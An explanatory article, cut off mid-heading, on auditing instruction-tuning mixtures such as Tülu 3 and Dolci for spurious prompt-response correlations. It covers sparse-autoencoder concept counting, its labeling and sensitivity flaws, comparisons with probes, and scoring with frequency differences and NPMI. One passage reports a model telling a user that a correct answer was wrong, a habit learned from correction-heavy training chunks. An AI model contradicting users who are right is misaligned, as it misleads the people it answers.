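# Finding spurious correlations learned from instruction-tuning data by comparing concept frequencies

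## Instruction-tuning data and the correlations it can teach by accident

In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, the developer of an AI assistant takes a language model that can already predict text and trains it on pairs of prompts and responses to imitate the responses. The pairs usually come from many separate datasets, which can contain unplanned correlations between features of prompts and features of responses. If the coding questions in the data happen to be worded more formally than the other questions, a model may learn to answer formally worded questions with code. Researchers look for such correlations by counting concepts, which are properties of a text that a person can name, such as "contains LaTeX" or "expresses hope". They compare how often each concept occurs in different datasets, or how often two concepts occur together in a prompt and its response.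 A common tool for counting concepts is the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a short list of labelled features.

### The training stages

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Mid-training continues on 100 billion tokens that the developers selected for mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter stage then lets the model handle longer text.

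Post-training begins with SFT, which raises the probability that the model assigns to each response in the data when it sees the paired prompt. Preference tuning comes next, usually by direct preference optimization (DPO). Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, and training raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own responses, and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as a match with the known answer to a math problem or a set of tests for code. Olmo 3 adds a second language model as judge for open-ended chat. This last stage supplies no responses to imitate, so an auditor can count pairings of prompt and response directly only in the SFT and preference data.

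The training stages overlap more than their names suggest. The Olmo 3 mid-training mix already contains instruction data, with 1.1% of its tokens coming from the SFT set of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, and 5% from Flan, an older collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, also starts its SFT from a model that has already been through SFT on about 2.3 million examples with long written-out reasoning. The finished model could have learned a habit at any of these points.

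### How an open mixture comes together

Developers call the combined training set a mixture. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 component datasets that supply 939,344 SFT prompts. Dolci is the post-training data for Olmo 3. Its SFT mixture for the Instruct model has 2,152,112 prompts from 22 components, many of them carried over from Tülu 3. The table covers every component with at least 50,000 prompts in either mixture, with some related sets grouped in one row.

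| Component | Content | Prompts in Tülu 3 SFT | Prompts in Dolci Instruct SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Real users' chats with a model | 100,000 | 302,406 |
| Persona math (three sets) | Synthetic math problems | 219,940 | 219,937 |
| OpenMathInstruct 2 | Math problems | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| NuminaMath-TIR | Math problems, many solved with Python | 64,312 | none |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | Coding problems | 107,276 | 107,270 |
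| Dolci Python Algorithms | Coding problems | none | 186,345 |
| Precise instruction following (a different set in each) | Prompts with checkable constraints on the response | 29,980 | 136,833 |
| OpenThoughts3+ Science | Science questions | none | 99,268 |
| FLAN | Classical language tasks | 89,982 | 89,981 |
| Aya | Multilingual prompts | 100,000 | 99,987 |
| CoCoNot, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak | Requests to refuse or handle with care | 110,983 | 110,295 |
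| Logic puzzles and verifiable reasoning | Problems with checkable answers | none | 470,454 |
| Tool use | Calls to outside functions | none | 227,579 |

Other language models wrote much of this text. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept existing responses if a person or a leading model had written them, and otherwise generated new ones with OpenAI's GPT-4o. To get varied new math and coding problems, they gave GPT-4o about 250,000 short character sketches, or personas (such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks"), and asked for a problem to suit each. GPT-4o then wrote the math solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. The personas vary the topics of the problems but do much less to vary the solutions, because a single model writes all the solutions of each kind from the same directions and can repeat a stock phrase or layout across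 a hundred thousand responses.

Instructions about format are another source of regularity. Lambert and colleagues wrote 33 seed instructions by hand, covering 25 types of constraint such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and had GPT-4o expand them into 29,980 examples. These examples are meant to teach the model to follow the constraint, so it belongs in the prompt. FLAN, by contrast, puts older benchmark questions into fixed templates, and the template wording stays in the prompt although it is only a by-product of how the dataset was built. Training treats both the same way, as text that comes before a certain kind of response.

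About a third of Dolci's Instruct prompts come from components that appear at almost the same size in Tülu 3, according to the counts in the two papers. An accidental pairing in one mixture may therefore also appear in the other. An auditor still has to check, because the Olmo team replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones from GPT-4.1, so the responses can differ even where the prompts are the same.

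Both teams chose their components largely by benchmark score. Lambert and colleagues added and removed datasets to improve weak skills, and filtered out empty messages, certain keywords and overlaps with test questions. The Olmo team added up to 100,000 examples of one category at a time to a small base mix and compared the results. This kind of selection removes a spurious link between the wording of prompts and the style of responses only if the link lowers a score.

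Even the broad composition of a mixture creates correlations. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label every example in Tülu 3 and in SmolTalk, an open mixture of similar size. Math makes up 36% of Tülu 3, but 95% of Tülu 3's conversations are a single exchange, and multi-turn math conversations are almost absent. SmolTalk's conversations are mostly multi-turn, and some of those are about math. Training on Tülu 3 alone therefore gives a model almost no examples of how to continue a math conversation after the first answer.

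### Why outsiders work on open mixtures

Most developers don't release their post-training data. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had public post-training data. Many companies publish a model's weights, which lets outsiders observe its behaviour but not count how often concepts appear in its training data. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come with their data, training code and the checkpoints saved between stages.

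Other groups have used these releases. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data, repeats SFT on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with the Dolci data, and runs preference tuning and reinforcement learning from the matching released checkpoints. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applies the Olmo 3 SFT and preference data to models with a different pretraining history. A university group could afford such work. SFT of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took six hours on 32 GPUs, or about $400 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. However, these models are small by current standards and their recipes may differ from those of commercial laboratories, so a correlation in Dolci is not evidence that a closed model's data contains the same correlation.

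### When a correlation is spurious

Let A be a feature of a prompt and B a feature of a response. P(B | A) is the share of responses with B among examples whose prompt has A, and P(B | not A) is the same share among examples whose prompt lacks A. A and B correlate in the dataset if the two shares differ. The correlation is spurious if it is not part of the task the developer meant to teach.

An invented example shows why that last condition matters. In a mixture of 10,000 pairs, 500 prompts mention a dog, and 400 of the responses to them recommend a visit to the vet. Among the remaining 9,500 pairs, 95 responses do so. P(B | A) is then 0.80 and P(B | not A) is 0.01. A developer building an assistant for a veterinary practice may want this correlation, but the developer of a general chatbot would call it spurious, even though the counts are the same, since people also ask for poems about dogs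 and names for puppies. The counts would also be the same if all 500 prompts described a sick dog. The data would then fit both the rule "recommend a vet when an animal is ill" and the rule "recommend a vet when a dog comes up", and no example in the set would distinguish them.

Some researchers define spurious correlations without reference to what a developer intended. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in language understanding tasks every correlation between a simple feature and the correct label is spurious, because the answer ought to depend on the text as a whole. That is too strict for instruction data, where the words "in French" in a prompt should change the response. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead counts a trait as spurious if it is independent of the task in the broad pretraining distribution but correlated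 with it in the fine-tuning data. An algorithm can use this definition, but it would flag many correlations that developers want, such as medical answers always ending with a pointer to a doctor. Developer intent is harder to measure, but it determines whether anyone would want the correlation removed.

The problem is older than chat assistants. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) examined datasets in which crowd workers had written a second sentence to follow from, contradict or be neutral towards a first. It showed that a simple classifier could often identify the relation from the second sentence alone. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same kind of artifacts when language models wrote the second sentences.

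### Chunky post-training

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traces many of these correlations to the way developers assemble the data. They combine chunks that each have a purpose, such as teaching coding, refusals or a sympathetic tone. Each chunk also has incidental traits, such as a typical phrasing or layout. In the combined training set, these traits predict the behaviours, so the model can learn to rely on the traits.

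Checking each chunk separately can miss a correlation that arises only when the chunks are merged. Suppose one chunk consists entirely of coding problems, 30% of them in formal language, and a second chunk of equal size consists of ordinary chat without code, 1% of it formal. Within either chunk, wording is unrelated to whether the response contains code, because all of the responses do or none do. In the combined set, 97% of the formal prompts have code in the response, compared with 41% of the other prompts. These figures are invented, but Murray and colleagues traced a link of this kind in Tülu 3.

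*idSCD* (2026) starts from the same observation for text classifiers. It proposes using each dataset's accidental links between keywords and labels as a fingerprint for inferring whether the dataset was in a model's training mixture.

Murray and colleagues distinguish their subject from earlier work on shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy cue even though the correct feature is well defined. Post-training data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop. A few hundred examples of correcting a mistaken user don't show what the model should do when a user is right. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Murray and colleagues use "chunky" fairly broadly, and the term fits some cases better than others. A single component can also contain a spurious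 correlation, for instance when one template shaped both sides of its pairs.

### What an audit can claim

Auditors may claim that a correlation is in the data, that the trained model shows the same correlation in its behaviour, or that the data caused that behaviour. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the next.

Counting concepts in the data is enough to show that it contains a correlation, without any training or access to the finished model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an odd pairing in a sample of 10,000 examples from Tülu 3, and treats it as a hypothesis about the model that still needs testing. This caution is justified because a model may not learn every correlation in its data, and a later training stage can undo what it did learn.

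Showing that a model follows a correlation in its training data requires running the model. Researchers usually take a set of prompts, add or remove the suspected trigger (the prompt feature thought to set off the response) without changing the substance, and compare how often the response feature appears. With closed models, outsiders can document the behaviour this way but cannot examine the data behind it.

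A match between data and behaviour does not show that the data caused the behaviour. The base model may have learned the same behaviour from web text, or a different component of the training data may be responsible. In Olmo 3, deleting a Tülu 3 component from the SFT data does not remove it from the mid-training data.

The most direct way to test for a cause is to retrain on changed data. Ettinger and colleagues did this to study formatting in mid-training, using Tülu 3 examples with and without the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. With the tokens present, the model kept producing them in its answers, the scoring software could no longer read many of those answers, and the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. When they kept the chat layout but replaced the special tokens with ordinary text, the score was 46.02, which shows that the tokens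 caused the failure rather than the layout.

Few effects are that large, and results vary between training runs. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter SFT model on the same data with three random seeds, and the average benchmark score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A small change after a single retraining run could therefore be due to chance. Murray and colleagues retrained on altered SFT data without repeating the full reinforcement learning pipeline that follows, and they report preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen what a model learned in SFT. Such an experiment can show how the data affected the SFT model, but the size of the effect in the released model remains uncertain.

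## Counting concepts in a dataset with a sparse autoencoder

To look for unplanned pairings in a mixture, an auditor first needs a record of which concepts occur in which texts. Nobody can write the full list of concepts in advance, because the pairings of interest are the ones the developers never thought of. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Nick Jiang, Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues get the list from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They pass each text through a language model, use the SAE to mark which of about 65,000 concepts are present, and store the result as a row of ones and zeros.

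### From text to ones and zeros

A language model processes text token by token, and each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activation x. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each seems to respond to several concepts. An SAE is a separate, much smaller network that rewrites x as a longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

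a = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Va + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function σ sets weak or negative values to zero, x̂ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts the matrices W and V and the vectors b and c. Each entry of a is a latent.

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping the number of active latents small. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes two common ways to do this. One adds a penalty that grows with the sum of the latents' values, and the other keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. The reasoning behind both is that a large collection of text covers a vast number of concepts but a single sentence involves only a few. If only a few latents can be active on each token, the reconstruction is best when each latent represents something that recurs as a unit. In practice, many latents match a concept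 that a person can name, though the training objective doesn't require this.

Jiang and colleagues used an SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, using text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The SAE has 65,536 latents. An average of 121 are active on each token, according to an earlier post on the project by its first authors, Nick and Lily.

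Llama 3.3 70B is only the reader model here. Researchers usually train an SAE on the model they want to understand, but an auditor of training data wants to understand the texts, and any capable model can process texts regardless of their source. The same reader model and SAE can therefore be used on Tülu 3, Dolci and the outputs of closed models. An active latent is evidence about the text and about Llama, but it does not show that the audited model represents the same concept.

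A text has many tokens, so the SAE produces many values for each latent. Jiang and colleagues keep only the largest value for each latent (maximum pooling), which gives 65,536 numbers for a text of any length. They call this list an SAE embedding. To count concepts, they then mark each concept as present or absent. In their appendix, a concept is present if its latent activates on at least one token, but in their main text it must activate on more than one.

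The three invented training pairs below illustrate the result. Suppose that three of the latents are labeled "programming", "places in France" and "enthusiasm". In the second prompt, the France latent might have a value of 4.1 on "Paris", 3.8 on "France" and zero on every other token. The maximum is 4.1, so the prompt gets a 1 for that latent.

| Prompt | Response | Prompt: programming | Prompt: France | Prompt: enthusiasm | Response: programming | Response: France | Response: enthusiasm |
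|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string in Python. | Sure! Use s[::-1]. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I love Paris! What else should I see in France? | The castles of the Loire. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort a list in Python. | Happy to help! Call sorted(x). | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both programming prompts have enthusiastic responses, and the travel prompt does not. An auditor who merged each prompt with its response would miss this pattern, because all three rows would then contain enthusiasm, from the user in the travel row and from the assistant in the other two. Three pairs are too few to establish a correlation, but over thousands of pairs, a score such as normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) can identify prompt and response concepts that occur together more often than expected by chance.

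Even with separate columns, a latent could activate inside the response because of something in the prompt if the reader model processes both as one text. This is because the model's activations on a token depend on everything before it. Processing the prompt and response separately avoids this, but the reader model then lacks context it may need for a short response like "Yes, both of them."

### How a latent gets its label

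Training does not label the latents. To label one, Jiang and colleagues give a language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten texts on which the latent activates, with markers around the tokens where it does, and ten on which it does not activate. They instruct the model to consider the words before the markers as well, since a latent may activate only at the end of the phrase it responds to. The model returns a short label, such as "mentions of dogs", and a sentence beginning "This document" that a judge can later mark as true or false of any text.

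Goodfire had already published labels for 61,521 of the latents. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the other 4,015 are missing because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content. This gap matters to an auditor looking for links between, say, a nationality and insults.

The published labels are based on chat conversations and can be misleading for other text. Nick and Lily describe a test in which the team compared ordinary chatbot responses with versions rewritten to sound "organized", which in practice meant a list of questions and answers. One of the three latents that differed most was labeled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms", but the rewritten responses had nothing to do with Qt, a software toolkit. The latent was probably activating on the "Q" that introduced each question.

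For this reason, Jiang and colleagues rewrite labels before relying on them. When they compare models' responses, they take the 200 latents whose frequencies differ most and relabel each one using examples from those responses. They then use a second prompt to merge overlapping labels into at most ten hypotheses. This prompt includes an instruction to ignore any label that does not fit its marked tokens.

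Other SAEs have wrong labels too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B that picked out Italian items almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed this latent, while ranking latents by frequency and then reading the texts would have found it. Reading the texts is slow, but it remains the best protection against a bad label.

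### Word counts, dense embeddings and asking a language model

Counting words takes far less compute than running a 70-billion-parameter reader model, and the meaning of a word count is clear. It would also work well for the stock phrases in synthetic responses. It fails for properties without a fixed wording, such as sarcasm, and it cannot distinguish "Java" the language from Java the island. Topic models, which group words that tend to appear together, help more with ambiguous words than with properties like sarcasm.

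A dense embedding model takes context into account and turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. An auditor can use these embeddings to measure how far apart two datasets are, but the numbers have no labels, so they don't show what the difference is. Dense embeddings also tend to capture what a text is about better than how it is written. Jiang and colleagues searched chatbot responses for cases where the model was stuck in a loop. OpenAI's embedding model returned a passage about a model losing its context memory, while the SAE returned a response that looped, repeating "de la peur et de la peur".

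They also tested how much of the SAE's information a dense embedding contains by training a classifier to predict from the embedding whether each latent was active. Latents for religious ceremonies and for silver, copper and bronze were among the easiest to predict. Those for command-line arguments and web addresses were among the hardest, although their labels were about as accurate. Format properties like these matter in an audit because the way developers build a dataset can introduce them.

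SAE embeddings work better than other embeddings for some properties and worse for others. The same study scored searches by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the matching texts come first. For looping responses, the SAE scored 0.532, against 0.129 for OpenAI embeddings with example phrases from a language model. The SAE did worse than the OpenAI embeddings on brief responses (0.434 against 0.657) and on documents containing a question about programming (0.197 against 0.759). For brief responses, the best-matching latent was labeled "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which describes a text that asks for brevity rather than one that is brief. An auditor who trusted the nearest-sounding label would get a poor count of either property.

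The remaining alternative is to show a language model the documents and ask it what stands out. It can describe any property, without a fixed dictionary, and it does well on simple comparisons. Jiang and colleagues tested both this method and the SAE on film descriptions sorted by genre and on chatbot responses rewritten in a known tone. GPT-5 scored how closely each method's top differences matched the true one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The language model averaged 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones, while the SAE averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones.

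Two million training pairs don't fit in any context window, so a language model has to work through them in batches and then summarize its own summaries, and it can lose a small but consistent pattern along the way. An SAE chooses labels for every document from the same set, so they are easy to count across the dataset. The SAE embeddings can also be reused for the next comparison, while the language model has to start again. To find what set three recent models apart from their competitors, the SAE method processed 3.5 million tokens, while the two language-model methods processed 25.3 and 27.5 million. For a single pair of models the gap was much smaller, at 0.7 million against 1.7 and 1.3 million. Most of the SAE method's tokens in the larger comparison went through Llama 3.3 70B, so the saving in money depends on the prices of the models.

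A language model also tends to report correlations that make sense. When asked for correlations in a sample of Tülu 3, Gemini listed requests for JSON (a data format) with responses in JSON, and mathematical problems with step-by-step derivations. Both correlations are real, but they are part of the task rather than spurious. An SAE doesn't filter correlations by whether they make sense, so it returns many meaningless ones that a person then has to sort through.

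### When a latent stays silent

A label describes what the texts that activate a latent have in common, but it gives little information about how often the latent stays inactive on texts that contain the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had language models write new texts with the same properties as a latent's activating examples, then checked whether the latent activated on them. Many latents with clear, consistent examples often failed to activate on the new texts, even though human raters confirmed that these resembled the originals. A 0 in the table is therefore weaker evidence that a text lacks the concept than a 1 is that the text contains it.

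Comparisons between datasets become misleading when a latent misses a larger share of cases in one dataset than in another. Missing the same share in every dataset has little effect. Suppose that 20% of the texts in both a chat dataset and a mathematics dataset express doubt, and that the latent detects 90% of these cases in chat but only 45% in mathematics. The measured frequencies will be 18% in chat and 9% in mathematics, even though doubt is equally common in both.

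Two known defects of SAEs make such uneven counting likely. The first is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small SAE is spread over several in a larger one. Apologies, for example, might split into apologies for a mistake and apologies that come with a refusal. Each latent's count is then lower than the total for apologies, and a correlation with apologies in general may not stand out in either count. Grouping related latents into clusters partly fixes this.

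Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent stops activating on certain cases because a more specific latent covers them. For instance, a latent for words beginning with L may activate on "lamp" and "ladder" but not on "lion", because the latent for lions already carries the first-letter information. The general latent's activating examples don't reveal the problem, because they exclude the cases it misses. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both defects with such first-letter tasks on Gemma Scope, a set of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It found more absorption in SAEs that were wider (had more latents) or sparser (had fewer active at a time). Tian and colleagues likewise found that average sensitivity fell as width grew, across seven SAE variants.

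Peng and colleagues reply that once a latent has led a researcher to a concept, the researcher can have the data annotated for that concept directly and discard the latent's counts. Annotation will expose any pattern that was an artefact of a faulty latent, so it works well against false alarms, including the false factor of two above. It doesn't help with a correlation whose latents failed to fire so often that it never became a candidate, because researchers only annotate the data for candidate concepts. Finding nothing in an audit is therefore weak evidence that a mixture is free of spurious correlations.

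### What maximum pooling discards

Maximum pooling keeps only a latent's strongest activation in each response. It discards how often the latent was active, where it was active, and what else was active nearby. A response with one exclamation mark and a response with thirty are both recorded as 1. Responses that open with an apology and responses that end with one are also recorded the same way, although a model could learn either habit separately. Two concepts count as occurring together even if they come from unrelated paragraphs of a response.

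Text length also affects the counts, because a longer text gives each latent more chances to activate. A latent that activates by mistake on one token in 10,000, independently each time, will mark about 1% of 100-token texts as containing the concept, but about 9.5% of 1,000-token texts. If one component of a mixture has much longer responses than another, thousands of latents may seem to differ between them for that reason alone. Raising the threshold or comparing texts of similar length would reduce the problem.

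Pooling also helps because a detector that uses a single token can miss a concept that appears early in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents for 60 yes-or-no questions about texts. Classifiers that used latents from only the last token rarely beat those trained on the model's ordinary activations. Classifiers that used each latent's maximum over all tokens did so 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary classifiers also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens, so most of the gain had come from using more of the text rather than from the SAE.

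### Texts and concepts out of reach

Goodfire's service accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so Jiang and colleagues analysed only texts shorter than that. SAEs in general don't have this limit. Because of it, the results don't cover long conversations or long written-out reasoning, of which the Olmo 3 training data contains a great deal. If long texts were cut to fit, the counts would miss habits that appear at the end of a response.

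An SAE also cannot count a concept for which it has no latent. Its latents depend on the text used to train it, and a latent that works on one kind of text may fail on another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, identified with chat-formatted text, did not carry over when the same model processed web pages.

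A latent can also miss its concept in other languages. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. A latent like this would undercount its concept in the multilingual Aya component of Tülu 3.

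### Does a bigger reader model help?

Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE with one for Llama 3.1 8B that, as far as they know, had the same design, number of latents and training text. They took 1,000 texts from each of three sources: the Pile (a broad collection of web pages, code and papers), abstracts of biology papers, and GPT-5's responses to chatbot users. From each SAE they drew 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the texts. A language model judged whether each text had the property described by a latent's label. They used these judgments to calculate each latent's F1 score, which is high only if the latent finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

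With labels rewritten for each source, the larger model had a clearly higher median F1 on the GPT-5 responses, the source most like the SAEs' training text, but there was no significant difference on the Pile or the biology abstracts. With the original chat-based labels, each model's scores were similar across all three sources, though the 8-billion-parameter model's were more scattered. The team concluded that a bigger reader model is not enough, and that better latents will have to come from changes to SAEs themselves. But the test covered only common latents. A spurious correlation may involve a response concept present in 1% of the data, and the F1 scores for latents that rare could be quite different.

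The width of the SAE seems to matter more than the size of the reader model. The team repeated its main tests on Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Both recovered some of the known genres and tones. The wider one did better, but still noticeably worse than the Llama SAE. In a harder test, the team hid a few texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among ordinary texts. The wider SAE recovered some of these correlations amid a lot of noise, and the narrower one recovered none, probably because it often lacked the relevant latents. For example, none of its labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic".

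Gemma 2 2B differs from Llama 3.3 70B in family and size, and it had no instruction tuning, so the gap between the two can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The two Gemma SAEs are easier to compare because they use the same reader model. That comparison favors the wider SAE, whereas the work on absorption and sensitivity favors narrower ones. A wider SAE covers more concepts but detects each one less reliably, and coverage appears to matter more for finding unexpected correlations.

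### Simple probes and the case against SAEs

The most serious doubts come from comparisons with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one concept that the researcher has chosen. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or a headline made the front page. They tested whether adding probes that used only SAE latents to five standard kinds of probe would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on fresh examples. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes gave no overall advantage when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

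The team had hoped for better results. Subhash and Josh's post on the same project once had a title that answered the question of what SAE probes are good for with "Absolutely something!", but they explain in the post that their results became "substantially more negative" after further work.

In one of their case studies, a dataset of human and AI-written texts contained a spurious correlation. A single latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it activated mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a detector trained on this dataset could score well by checking the last character. The team found the flaw with the SAE, but they would also have found it with an ordinary logistic regression probe. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, it was also most active on punctuation.

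Peng and colleagues accept these results but dispute how widely they apply. They point out that in each test where SAEs failed, the researcher named the concept at the start. SAEs do worse on such tests partly because an imperfect reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. They succeed on tasks where the researcher is trying to discover the concept, such as finding which properties of a headline predict clicks.

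Their distinction fits the search for spurious correlations in instruction data fairly well. In the full-stop case, a probe could be trained on an existing label, human or AI, but an instruction mixture has no such label. With 65,536 latents on each side, there are about 4.3 billion possible pairings of a prompt concept with a response concept, and an auditor would need the SAE's list of concepts before training probes for them. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a simple classifier yields one coarse feature, while an SAE can separate several.

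The negative results are still a reason not to use latents for the final figures. Once an auditor knows which two concepts to look for, a probe or a language-model judge will usually count them more accurately. Jiang and colleagues check many of their findings with a judge, which they instruct to answer "NO" when unsure. Such checks are expensive, and when the team measured correlations in 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile, it had the judge label only 1,000 of each.

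## Comparing frequencies and testing pairs of concepts

When every text is stored as a row of ones and zeros, an auditor can compare how often a concept occurs in two datasets, or measure how often a prompt concept and a response concept occur in the same training pair. Both calculations are short, but they return far more results than anyone can read, and many of these results come from chance, overlapping labels or the way the developers combined their sources.

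### Frequency differences

The concept frequency f(D) of a latent is the share of documents in dataset D in which the latent is active. The frequency difference between datasets D and E is

d = f(D) − f(E)

If 30% of the responses in dataset D contain a numbered list and 12% of those in dataset E do, the difference is 18 percentage points. Dataset diffing ranks all latents by this difference. D and E can also be two splits of one dataset. An auditor who notices an odd phrase in some responses can put the prompts that led to it in D and all other prompts in E. The top-ranked latents are then candidates for what triggers the phrase.

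For more than two datasets, Jiang and colleagues compare a target with the highest frequency among the others:

d = f(target) − max f(other)

This works well for finding what makes one model's responses unique, but it can hide a pattern in a mixture. If two math components share a layout that no other component has, the difference is close to zero for both. It would be safer to compare each component with all the others pooled together.

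The 200 latents that the team relabeled for each comparison also had to differ in frequency by more than 0.03, or 3 percentage points. This absolute cut-off favors common concepts. A rise from 50% to 54% passes, while a rise from 0.1% to 2% fails even though the concept has become twenty times as frequent. An auditor looking for rare triggers would also need to rank by ratio.

The same counts can reveal a trend across several datasets. The team collected responses from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, to 1,000 chat prompts and kept the latents whose frequency rose with every release. After relabeling these latents and checking the results with a language-model judge, they found that each generation gave more explanations that acknowledged trade-offs or critiques. Offers of personalized follow-up help began with GPT-4.1.

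### Scoring pairs with NPMI

For a prompt concept A and a response concept B, let P(A) and P(B) be their frequencies and P(A, B) the share of training pairs that have both. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this share with the one expected if A and B were unrelated, and normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) rescales the result:

PMI = log [ P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

NPMI = PMI / (−log P(A, B))

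The denominator is the highest PMI that two concepts with this joint frequency could have. NPMI is therefore 1 if the concepts always occur together, 0 if they occur independently, and close to −1 if they almost never occur together.

In the invented dataset below, 1,000 of 10,000 prompts have concept A, 400 responses have concept B, and 360 pairs have both.

| | B in response | No B in response | Total |
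|---|---|---|---|
| A in prompt | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |
| No A in prompt | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

If A and B were unrelated, about 40 pairs would have both (0.10 × 0.04 × 10,000). The actual number is nine times as high, so NPMI is log 9 / −log 0.036, or about 0.66. B appears in 36% of the pairs with A and 0.4% of the pairs without it.

NPMI is symmetric, so it doesn't show that 90% of the responses with B follow a prompt with A while only 36% of the prompts with A lead to B. The direction matters in an audit because the trained model gets the prompt and produces the response. Jiang and colleagues also considered conditional occurrence, the larger of P(A | B) and P(B | A), which would be 0.90 here. They preferred NPMI because so many pairs had high conditional occurrence that it was hard to choose a cut-off. Conditional occurrence also ignores how common each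 concept is. If 95% of all responses are polite, every unrelated prompt concept will score about 0.95 with politeness.

The weakness of NPMI is that it favors rare pairs of concepts. Suppose two other concepts occur in the same ten of the 10,000 training pairs and nowhere else. Then P(A), P(B) and P(A, B) are all 0.001, and NPMI is log 1,000 / −log 0.001, which is exactly 1. These ten training pairs outrank the 360 in the table, although the 360 are much more likely to affect a model. If 20 prompt latents and 20 response latents are active on a single strange training pair and nowhere else, they produce 400 perfect scores.

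A minimum frequency removes such cases. When the team looked for links between prompts and responses that had grown stronger across OpenAI's models, they required an NPMI above 0.5 and a frequency above 1% for both concepts. About 70 pairs of latents remained. They picked one "largely out of interest", which linked role-play prompts to responses that treat objects as if they were alive. On 185 new role-play prompts, the behaviour did become more common over successive model generations, and GPT-5 showed it almost every time. In a large mixture, though, a 1% minimum can exclude concepts that have thousands of examples. In Dolci's Instruct data, it would exclude any concept found in fewer than about 21,500 prompt-response pairs.

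### Removing the obvious pairs

Most high-scoring pairs are concepts with related meanings, such as "dog" and "pet". To remove these pairs, Jiang and colleagues convert the two labels into dense embeddings and measure their similarity. On real text, they kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. They also dropped latents whose labels described only generic formatting or grammar, and pairs mostly active on the same token or neighbouring ones, since such pairs often turned out to be one concept with two labels.

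Each filter can also remove something an auditor wants to find. The labels "mentions of dogs" and "recommends a veterinarian" may well be too similar to pass the similarity filter, yet a model that recommends a vet whenever a dog comes up has learned a spurious correlation. Dropping formatting labels can hide a layout pattern that comes from one component dataset. The similarity filter also depends on accurate labels, because a wrong label can make a trivial pair look surprising or vice versa.

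### Testing for chance

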